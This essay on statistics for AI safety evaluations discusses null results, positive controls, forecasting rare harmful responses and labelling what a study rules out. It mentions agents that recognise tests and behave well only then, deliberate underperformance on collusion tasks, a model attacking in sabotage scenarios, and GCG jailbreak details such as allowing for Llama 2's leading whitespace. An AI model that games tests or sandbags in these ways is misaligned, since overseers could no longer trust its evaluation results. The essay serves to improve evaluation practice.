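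Reblitz-Richardson took this measurement in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the point in the text where the model decides whether to refuse. Directions known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions drawn to match the model's usual activations. Because even the known moral directions scored low at this point, a low score for the refusal direction would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

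The activations there vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions overlap with almost anything. More examples would have made the scores more precise but not meaningful. Reblitz-Richardson treats a control that scores below the random baseline as a sign of an invalid measurement at that position. The evidence comes from a single research programme, and the paper establishes each of its six failure modes on only one or two models.

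### Planted signals and a check that failed

Nadaf (2026) used controls of this kind throughout *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Under one hypothesis, there would be a "flat" direction, along which the model could change with almost no increase in loss (the error that training minimises). Nadaf measured how quickly the loss grew along each direction, expressed as an exponent. An exponent of 2 means the loss grows with the square of the distance, as at any ordinary minimum, while a higher exponent means the loss is flatter near the minimum.

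The exponent for the suspect directions was 2.001, so there was no flat direction. This null result would mean little if the method returned 2 for everything, so Nadaf had planted two artificial directions with exponents of 2 and 4. The method returned 2.00 and 4.00.

Before measuring a real model, Nadaf simulated the main statistics on synthetic data, with and without a planted effect. Three of the six simulations led Nadaf to change the design. One showed that the percentage of misaligned answers was a fragile measure, so Nadaf made the average alignment score the primary measure instead.

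One of the later checks failed. A planned measurement needed a dose of an internal intervention at which the model was broadly misaligned but still coherent. Across the doses tried, the model became incoherent before it became broadly misaligned. Nadaf recorded the result as undefined because a zero would have looked like a measured result.

Passing a positive control does not guarantee enough power. Nadaf tested whether an edit could remove broad misalignment with less damage to the model's ability to portray a bad character. A control edit reduced measured misalignment by 0.409, compared with 0.122 for a random edit, which showed that the test could detect a large effect. The difference of interest was not significant. When Nadaf counted every test item separately, the interval for that difference lay within the equivalence margins. When related items were counted as one cluster, the interval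 extended beyond the margins and the result became inconclusive, because the effective sample was too small to exclude a modest effect.

### Models that recognise a test, and tests unlike real use

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Kaur points out that the q₁ measured with a positive control is too high if the reference model doesn't recognise the test but the model under evaluation does.

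Runs can also depend on each other because the agent may recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous agent would recognise the test and behave well in every run. A dangerous agent then has at least a 20 percent chance of producing a clean result, however many runs there are. If an acceptable agent always passes, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable cannot fall below 0.2. Someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of danger at no less than one in six after a million clean runs.

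Evaluators can train a model on similar tasks to bring out its full ability, but this adds further assumptions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model deliberately underperforms only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and the collusion task is in the test half, training won't correct the behaviour. With only ten tasks, the developer can't rely on random assignment to spread such behaviour across both halves. The training also works only if it rewards full effort, which is difficult when people can't recognise or demonstrate the best the model could do.

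Test prompts can also differ from the prompts a model receives in use. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test result places no limit on failures in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Textual similarity averaged 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The real queries were ordinary conversations, so the benchmarks could still resemble the attacks they were designed to imitate.

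Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get round any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully about once in a million times to the original wording and 19 percent of the time to the worst of the 25 alternatives. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but a user who tries several versions searches in a similar way.

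### When one campaign is worth thousands of prompts

A test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide a lot of evidence in very few trials. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that elicits harm from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds of danger. Someone who started with even odds would now put the probability of danger at 10 percent.

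If a dangerous model fails on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent, evaluators would need about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set to get 3.17 bits. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five failures to find anything provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the discriminating campaign.

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the calculation and did not measure them for any real procedure. The comparison with 4,400 prompts also holds only if both tests address the same danger. A campaign designed to reveal a hidden goal and a benchmark of harmful requests might detect different problems, and then neither could replace the other.

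### Forecasting failures from the riskiest queries

Recording a response only as harmful or harmless discards information. Two queries may both draw harmless responses even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a harmful one and the other a 1 in 10 million chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

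Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They do this by sampling repeatedly or, for one exact harmful answer, by using the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at the top end. They fit that line and extend it to the score that one query in n would exceed, because a deployment of n queries would be expected to contain one such query.

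The forecast assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries, where p is a probability of harm. Suppose p is at least one in a million for the riskiest 1 percent of queries and at least one in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1 percent. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, so the forecast is that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase.

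| Number of queries | Expected probability of harm for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 percent | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01 percent | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2 percent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7 percent | Forecast |

Sampling each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have given a null result, with no hint of this growth.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single riskiest query, 72 percent of forecasts across all settings were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the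 time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests forecast the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword, and its forecasts were off by only a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. They also assume that the ten riskiest test queries already follow the straight line, which would not hold if a rare kind of query, absent from the test, were dangerous for a different reason. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a deployment with billions of queries would require extrapolating much further.

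### Estimating harmful responses too rare to sample

Estimating the probability of harm for each query takes many samples when that probability is low. If it is one in 10,000, a team that takes 500 samples has a 95 percent chance of seeing no harm. Angell and colleagues address this by using importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events.

They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations to make refusals less likely. They keep it close to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the original take over after the first few words. They use a tenth of the queries to search for the settings that should give the least noisy estimates. They then sample responses from the unsafe version, score each one for harm, and multiply each score by the response's probability under the original model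 divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weighted score across all samples estimates how often the original model would produce harmful responses.

For example, suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time, and each of those responses is 5,000 times less likely under the original. About 250 of 500 samples would be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. These weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

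On five models and the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, they compared the methods only on requests where 10,000 ordinary samples had found at least one harmful response. A request with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful response would usually have produced no harmful responses in that many samples, so the comparison does little to verify the smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

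The method requires access to the model's weights, a judge that recognises harm reliably, and an unsafe version of the model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, a modest sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without any warning. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, so the method remains untested on long agent runs.

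They also combined their estimates with extreme-value forecasting, using 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent. The predictions were close. But the 7,725 requests were 25 versions each of 309 originals. If the split was random across versions, as the description suggests, nearly every request in the 70 percent had another version of the same original in the 30 percent, which made the risk easier to forecast than it would be for new requests.

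### Pooling results from related tasks

Agent evaluations can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators often have only a few runs of each task. UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a statistical framework for such data, which usually has several levels: repeated attempts within a task, tasks within a subject area, and subject areas within a benchmark. Analysing each task alone gives very wide uncertainty intervals. Averaging all the runs together hides differences between tasks and treats repeated attempts as independent.

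A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates each task's failure rate and how much the rates vary between tasks. It pulls each task's estimate towards the average across tasks, more strongly when the task has few runs or when the tasks tend to be alike. A task with no failures in ten runs gets an estimate above zero, because the estimate also uses the results from the other tasks.

UK AISI tried the framework on three problems. One was measuring a single model across benchmarks of different sizes, and another was comparing two models. The comparison gave similar results to standard tests but a fuller account of the uncertainty. The third was testing whether more reasoning effort improved performance on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Models solved many of the GAIA tasks either every time or never, and conventional methods handle such results badly. A beta-binomial model, which allows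 for correlated attempts, fitted these results better than one that treated attempts as independent. UK AISI's account gives no figure for accuracy, so it doesn't show how many runs the method saves.

Pooling assumes that tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the failure rate on another, which can be a dangerous assumption for safety failures. Suppose one category of task has one failure in ten runs, while experience with other categories suggests a rate of 0.1 percent and is given the weight of 1,000 runs. The pooled estimate for the unusual category is only 0.2 percent. This is a sensible correction if the failure was a fluke, but it hides the best evidence of danger if the category really is different.

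### Ranking six null results

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, and evaluators obtain one of the null results below. The second column gives the chance that a single trial would reveal harm, first for a dangerous agent and then for an acceptable one.

| Null result | Dangerous, acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 discriminating campaigns | 90 percent, 10 percent | 0.01 | 1.2 percent |
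| 1 discriminating campaign | 90 percent, 10 percent | 0.11 | 10 percent |
| 5 campaigns that succeed against almost any agent | 90 percent, 85 percent | 0.13 | 12 percent |
| 1,000 unrelated prompts | 0.1 percent, 0.05 percent | 0.61 | 38 percent |
| 1,000 prompts in 40 families, ρ = 0.1 | 0.1 percent, 0.05 percent | 0.78 | 44 percent |
| 10,000 prompts that cannot bring out the behaviour | 0 percent, 0 percent | 1 | 50 percent |

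The two campaigns provide the strongest evidence, and the 10,000 prompts provide none. However, evaluators need further trials on known models to estimate the 90 and 10 percent rates for the campaigns. If they ran ten control campaigns on a dangerous agent and nine succeeded, the true rate could be as low as 61 percent. Two clean campaigns would then leave a 16 percent probability of danger, still well below the 38 percent left by 1,000 unrelated prompts. The success rate against dangerous agents would have to fall to about 30 percent before two clean campaigns were only as strong as the 1,000 prompts.

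The campaigns would be even weaker evidence if the agent could recognise them as tests. If a dangerous agent had a 20 percent chance of recognising both campaigns and behaving well throughout, the probability of danger after two clean campaigns would be about 20 percent instead of 1.2 percent.

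## The case for labelling small-sample null results as weaker, and the objections

A team that finds no sabotage in ten runs can publish the result as it stands, or it can add a warning that the evidence is weak. The argument for adding the warning has four premises:

1. A null result is evidence of safety only so far as it would be unlikely if the danger were present.
2. At the failure rates and effect sizes that matter, small runs often give a null result even when the danger is present.
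3. Readers take "none found" to mean "none" unless someone tells them otherwise.
4. In safety decisions, that misreading favours release.

The first premise follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio if we add the condition that a null result is less likely when the danger is present than when it is absent. The other three premises depend on facts about evaluations, readers and decisions.

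### Common harms and rare harms

Medical researchers have counted how often small studies could have missed important effects. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 that had found no significant difference. Only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between the treatments, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better.

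One of their examples is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although they reported a calculation that called for 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5 percent chance of reaching significance. A test at the 5 percent level reaches significance about that often when there is no difference, so the null result was practically no evidence against a difference of that size.

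A small null result can be strong evidence if a dangerous system would fail often. Ten clean runs nearly rule out an agent that attacks in 60 percent of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. Kaur makes this point against critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless, and sets out which claims a clean result permits. The table gives the number of independent trials needed for each claim, depending on how often a dangerous system would fail. For claims about the odds of danger, the comparison is with an acceptable system that fails half as often.

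| Claim after a clean result | Fails 1 percent of the time | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.001 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a calculated upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of danger have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous system would pass less than 5 percent of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
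| The odds of danger have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of danger have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports the tenfold claim for a harm with a 1 percent rate. Kaur considers that claim stronger than any in current system cards. For a harm with a 0.01 percent rate, the same result supports only the upper bound of one in 174. By the same formula, ten clean runs support the tenfold claim only if a dangerous system would fail at least 34 percent of the time.

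A label should therefore not depend on sample size alone. A thousand clean runs are enough to support every claim in the table's 1 percent column, but in the 0.1 percent column they don't even halve the odds. Which column applies depends on how widely people will use the system and how bad each failure would be. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail about a hundred times in a million, which may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers but not if they are attacks on outsiders. For severe harms, the second premise holds even for many studies that nobody would call small.

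### What readers make of "none found"

The octreotide researchers concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, but their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland wanted researchers to stop calling such trials "negative", because the word implies that a trial has shown there is no difference. Alderson (2004) reused their title for an editorial calling on researchers to report uncertain results clearly.

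Researchers still commonly misread a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result, published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. It estimates that 76 to 85 percent of such articles misread the result this way. Only 4 to 8 percent explicitly discussed the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it.

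Some of their choices raised the first figure. When an article contained several statements about a null result, they coded the one they found most revealing, which was very often the mistaken one. They also generally counted phrases such as "X did not predict Y" as errors. Two coders agreed on whether a statement was a misreading only 79 percent of the time. Counting only articles that claimed no effect in the population at large gives 54 to 62 percent. Three earlier surveys of psychology articles found 38, 63 and 72 percent.

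The figures are lower in another field. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 29 percent of 63 interpretations in abstracts claimed there was no effect, while 71 percent were cautious or ambiguous. But the cautious or ambiguous group included statements such as "These results suggest capuchin monkeys do not engage in indirect reciprocity", which many readers would take as a claim of no effect.

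These surveys all counted what researchers write, but the third premise is about what readers conclude. The wording plausibly affects the conclusion, since a reader who sees "no effect" in a discussion section has little reason to doubt it. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, lists reading inconclusive evidence as "no effect" among common mistakes. Better-informed readers may avoid this mistake. After learning the result of the Active Site biology trial, most of the forecasters either left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged or raised it. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for people who read only press releases and summaries than for specialists who read the whole paper.

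### Whether a confidence interval is enough

Someone who accepts the third premise might still prefer a confidence interval to a label, because an interval shows which rates or effects remain possible, while a label adds no data. But the octreotide researchers calculated an interval and still concluded that the treatments were equal.

Other researchers also make little use of the intervals they report. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance* examined a veterinary journal from 1997 to 2017 and found that most sections of articles that reported intervals did not interpret them. In 61 percent of discussion sections, the researchers used at least some intervals as significance tests, checking whether they included zero and ignoring how far they extended.

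*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how more than 15,000 researchers, students and professionals understand these statistics. Presenting estimates with intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates remained high. The review did not cover lay readers, who are unlikely to do better.

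An interval also doesn't show which effects would matter. An upper bound of 0.3 percent is reassuring if the concern is a 1 percent failure rate but not if it is 0.1 percent, so readers can't use the bound without knowing which applies. This is the best reason for adding a label, but it supports comparing the interval with a threshold rather than replacing the interval with a word such as "weak". Evidence that labels improve readers' judgement would strengthen the case. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed how people interpret p-values and intervals, so their findings show a problem but not that a label would fix it.

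### Where a null result enters the decision to release

In medicine, misreading a null result often delays the use of a good treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant benefit, but together they showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. The lack of significance in most of them had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. The error favoured caution, because doctors usually require positive evidence before they adopt a treatment.

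When the possible effect is a harm, the same error favours continuing whatever may be causing it. Altman and Bland asked whether the absence of clear evidence justified inaction on several suspected public health risks, including the transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") to people. Seven months later, the British government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. Not every suspected risk on their list turned out this way, but a null result could have hidden any of them.

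Safety cases show most clearly how a null result can lead to a decision to release an AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for one kind, the inability argument, in which a developer argues that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even without safeguards. Some of them worked at what was then the UK AI Safety Institute.

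Their example starts from the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this into specific threats, such as a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise using the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Since nobody can test that directly, they substitute capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a test system and find a hidden string. They then set a threshold, such as a cybersecurity apprentice's score. If evaluators find that the AI system doesn't enable a non-expert to reach that score, the conclusion is that it gives the non-expert no dangerous help, so this threat is of no concern.

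Every other claim in the chain depends on the null result. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* calls this chain "the implicit argument we make whenever we use capability evaluations" to show safety. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true once the evidence supports it, a simplification they acknowledge. Ten clean trials could therefore support the same initial claim and the same final conclusion as ten thousand. They discuss several ways the argument could fail, including evaluators' incentive to choose tasks the system does badly, but do not include too few trials. The independent reviews they recommend might catch the problem.

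The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. With a small sample, it should start to fall at lower observed success rates. If the threshold is a 20 percent success rate, a system with no successes in ten trials could still exceed it, because the upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent. More capable systems will also need arguments about safeguards. The institute expects those arguments to still rely on some inability claims, such as that a system can't cause harm intentionally, so null results will still matter.

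*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the fourth premise. It places dangers on a scale of severity and estimates a system's danger level as the highest severity that any test detects. It assumes that tests never detect a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can fall short of the true level but never exceed it. If tests detect dangers at a constant rate of k per unit of severity, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than d is e^(−kd), and the average shortfall is 1/k. Running fewer trials makes tests less sensitive, which lowers k, and halving k doubles the average shortfall.

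This model assumes no false detections, so its only errors are missed dangers. Real tests do produce some false alarms, like those the automated grader raised in the institute's sabotage evaluation. Human reviewers can check these, but a missed danger raises no alarm for them to check.

The fourth premise applies to null results about dangers, which are the ones developers cite as evidence of safety, but not to null results about safeguards. If a small trial finds no significant benefit from a new safeguard, a developer who misreads the result may abandon a safeguard that works or hold back a system that is safe enough to release.

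### How strong the evidence has to be

Kaur derives a threshold for release from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of releasing a dangerous system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice when the expected cost of release is no greater than the expected cost of delay:

P(dangerous) × L ≤ P(acceptable)

Both probabilities take the test result into account. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of danger after the test, which must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal the odds before the test, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. The likelihood ratio must therefore satisfy:

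likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose a regulator judges that releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be either. To justify release, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less, which is the hundredfold claim in the bottom row of the table. If a dangerous system fails in 1 percent of trials and an acceptable one fails half as often, the ratio after n trials without a failure is (0.99/0.995)^n, which falls to 0.01 at 915 trials. If the dangerous system fails in only 0.01 percent of trials, and the acceptable one still fails half as often, the regulator needs 92,097 trials without a failure.

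A loss ratio of 100 is hard to justify when the two systems' failure rates differ only by a factor of two. The rule assigns no loss to releasing the acceptable system, but if harm is proportional to the failure rate, that system would do half as much harm as the dangerous one. A better comparison is between the dangerous system and one that almost never fails. The regulator would then need 459 clean trials if the dangerous system's failure rate is 1 percent, and about 46,000 if it is 0.01 percent. These totals are half as large as before, but the rarer failure still takes a hundred times as many trials.

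Goemans and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of precision. They use a qualitative threshold for overall risk because nobody can yet evaluate numerical ones reliably, and attaching test scores to them would suggest rigour that doesn't exist. This is a good reason not to treat 915 as a pass mark. The rule still gives a useful sense of scale, since no reasonable choice of costs would make ten clean runs strong evidence against a 1 percent failure rate.

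The rule also answers the objection that other evidence may already make the danger improbable. If that evidence puts the probability of danger at 10 percent, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the required ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.09. In Kaur's original comparison, with a 1 percent failure rate, the regulator then needs 478 clean trials instead of 915. If the prior odds are 1 to 100 or lower, the rule permits release with no test.

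A decision to release a system can therefore be sound even when the null result comes from a small sample, but other evidence justifies that decision. Ten clean runs would lower a 10 percent probability of danger only to 9.6 percent, so the null result should still be labelled as weaker. The developer should cite the evidence it is relying on so that readers can judge whether that evidence applies to the new system.

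### Dangers that more trials would not reveal

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on a system's abilities, because evaluators can't tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent with one attempt at each and all of them with several. More trials with the old setup would have made the 5 percent estimate more precise, but would not have revealed that the model could do better.

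One objection is that if no sample is ever large enough, labelling only the small ones might give the large ones undeserved authority. This is sound as far as it concerns elicitation. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to every claim in a safety case, and an example shows how much the claims besides the test result can matter. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the test result is right about the tasks tested, and a 90 percent chance that each of four other claims is true: that the evaluators chose the right threats, the right tasks and the right threshold, and that they drew out the system's full ability. If these are independent, the whole argument has a 62 percent chance of holding. Enough extra trials to raise the first figure to 99.9 percent would raise the total only to 66 percent.

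But a large null result is still stronger than a small one. Even if a better scaffold might reveal more, a thousand clean trials rule out frequent failures under the conditions tested, which ten trials do not. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They consider this possible in principle but not yet achieved in practice. They are more pessimistic about systems that act on their own, which might use abilities that no evaluator has found. For those systems, a label based only on the number of trials would be misleading however many trials were run.

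Very rare failures can require more trials than anyone can run. If the limit is 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can support the hundredfold claim only when a dangerous system would fail more than about 0.009 percent of the time. When a harm may be too rare for a test to be useful, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

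### Unwelcome null results and small positive ones

Readers can use the label as an excuse to dismiss null results they don't like. Someone convinced that language models help novices make viruses could dismiss the Active Site trial as underpowered, even though its results rule out a gain as large as the one the team had planned to detect. The same person might accept a small study that found a large effect, although significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect.

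*Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful* reports that small trials in the major general medical journals have more exaggerated results, on average, than equally small trials published elsewhere. If AI research follows the same pattern, the small positive results that most people hear about will be among the least accurate. Attaching warnings only to null results would add to this imbalance in favour of positive results. It might also discourage teams from publishing small null results, leaving a record with too many positive ones.

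Evaluators can reduce this problem by applying the same standard to significant and null results. A small study that finds a significant effect should come with a warning that the size of the effect is uncertain, and a null result should come with a statement of what it rules out and what it leaves open. These warnings should still depend on the question being asked, because one confirmed success can show that a model is able to do something but not how often it would do it.

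### A label based on what the study could have detected

Given these objections, the label should depend on whether the study could have detected a danger large enough to matter, not on its sample size or whether it is called a "pilot". A pilot can even be larger than the confirmatory run that follows it.

For comparisons between groups, the equivalence test already works this way. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* recommends setting the margins at the smallest effect of interest, and *Null regions* adds that researchers should have good reasons for the margins they choose. When a test finds no failures, the corresponding check is whether the upper bound on the failure rate is below the rate of concern.

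A medical example shows how this changes the wording of a conclusion. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial whose researchers concluded that removing children's adenoids was not effective against further ear infections. The confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18 percent, so the trial did not justify that conclusion. The researchers had been looking for a reduction of 25 percent. If both figures are absolute, they could fairly have concluded that the operation had no benefit as large as 25 percentage points.

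Applied to null results from AI evaluations, the rule gives verdicts that don't follow sample size:

| Null result | Danger of concern | Limit of the data (95 percent) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false admissions in 20 components | 20 percent rate | 13.9 percent | Excluded |
| No sabotage in 10 runs | 1 percent rate | 26 percent | Not excluded |
| No sabotage in 1,000 runs | 1 percent rate | 0.3 percent | Excluded |
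| No sabotage in 1,000 runs | 0.1 percent rate | 0.3 percent | Not excluded |
| Active Site trial, 153 people | Gain of 15 percentage points | 6.9 points | Excluded |
| Active Site trial, 153 people | Doubling of the completion rate | 2.62 times | Not excluded |
| No sabotage in 10,000 runs that gave no opportunity for it | Any rate | None | Not excluded |

"Excluded" applies only to the conditions tested, and only if the trials are independent and a positive control has shown that the test can bring out the behaviour. Without a control, evaluators should mark the result as unable to exclude the danger, however many trials they ran. "Not excluded" doesn't mean the danger is likely.

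A developer that chooses the danger of concern could earn the better label by picking a failure rate that the study was bound to rule out, just as it could pick tasks that the system does badly. So someone other than the developer should set, or at least approve, the rate before the study begins. If people disagree about which rate matters, evaluators can label the same result against each proposed rate, as in the two rows for a thousand runs.

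## What to state beside a result

The labels "excluded" and "not excluded" depend on facts that "none found" leaves out, such as the number of trials and whether the test could have brought out the behaviour. A *study profile* is a short statement of these facts, printed next to the result. The term has no standard meaning, though most of the profile's contents come from existing reporting standards. The profile gives the run's purpose, the model version, what the team fixed in advance, the trial unit, the number of trials and the samples per prompt. It also gives the event count, the interval or upper bound, the minimum detectable effect, the positive control and the claim that the result supports.

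### Purpose, model version and advance decisions

A team that reports 20 clean runs may have been measuring how often an agent sabotages its work, or only checking that its scorer worked. The upper bound on the sabotage rate is 13.9 percent in both cases. But a team still checking its scorer may change the test after seeing the results, and it presumably plans a larger run. A reader who knows the 20 runs were a pilot can wait for the larger run rather than treat the pilot as the final result.

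Developers often test several versions of a model before releasing one, some with safeguards and some without. A version that refuses dangerous questions can score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. The zero is then evidence that the refusals work, but it doesn't show what someone could learn by getting round them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that requires developers to state which versions they tested, which safeguards were active and whether any tested version was the one they released. Models can also be mixed up by accident. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records from the scaffolding study because the wrong Gemini model had answered.

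The set-up can matter as much as the version. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 77 of 100 prompts with the format that Meta, the model's developer, recommends. When they left out the system message (standing instructions that come before the user's request), it succeeded on only 47. Other plausible set-ups gave between 71 and 85 successes, though with 100 prompts, chance could explain much of that spread.

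Readers also need to know what the team decided before it saw the results. A sample text in STREAM describes a test on which a score below 60 percent would rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. If a model scores 58 percent, that threshold is informative only if the evaluators chose it before seeing the score. STREAM gives full credit only to developers who state whether they set such thresholds before or after the evaluation.

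### Trials, samples and events

Another sample text in STREAM describes a test with 48 questions, and a third describes ten complete runs of a test. Suppose a team ran the 48-question test ten times and got no dangerous answers. Treating all 480 answers as independent gives an upper bound of 0.62 percent on the rate of dangerous answers, while counting each question once gives 6.1 percent. If a report gives a bound without saying what it counted as a trial, the reader can't tell which of these two calculations it used, and their results differ by about a factor of ten.

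Even the number of prompts can be unclear, because researchers often use only part of a public test set to save computing time. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and report that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, so a reader who sees "no harmful responses on HarmBench" might calculate an upper bound of 0.75 percent. If the team had used only 40 of the requests, the bound would be 7.2 percent, and it would apply only to requests like those 40, which could be easier than the rest.

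The profile also needs the number of samples per prompt, because a few samples can easily miss an intermittent failure.

The profile should give the event count as a whole number, because a rounded percentage can hide failures. Nine failures in 2,000 runs is 0.45 percent, which a table of whole percentages would show as 0, making the result look null. The count also depends on who or what scored the runs, so the profile should name the scorer and state whether people checked the verdicts.

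### What the test could have detected

Readers can calculate the upper bound from the counts, but many won't, so it belongs in the profile with its confidence level. For a comparison between two groups, the equivalent is the confidence interval for the difference.

The minimum detectable effect shows how large a danger the team had in mind when it chose the sample size. For a count of failures, it is the lowest failure rate that would give the study an 80 percent chance of producing at least one failure. That rate is 7.7 percent for 20 runs and 0.08 percent for 2,000. These figures are lower than the 95 percent upper bounds because they allow a 20 percent chance of seeing no failures instead of 5 percent. If a team planned to detect a failure rate of 8 percent and then announces that its agent is safe, a reader who knows the plan can see that the study was not designed to detect rarer failures.

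A positive control can reveal faults in a test that don't show in its results. Beyer and colleagues found one when they ran GCG on Llama 2, which begins its responses with a whitespace character that isn't visible in the text. They broke the model's safeguards on 91 percent of 100 prompts when the attack allowed for this character, but on only 63 percent when it didn't. A team using the second version would have thought the model much more resistant than it was, but could have noticed the shortfall by first running the attack on a model with a known success rate. The profile should therefore name the control and state how many times the test caught it, not just that a control existed.

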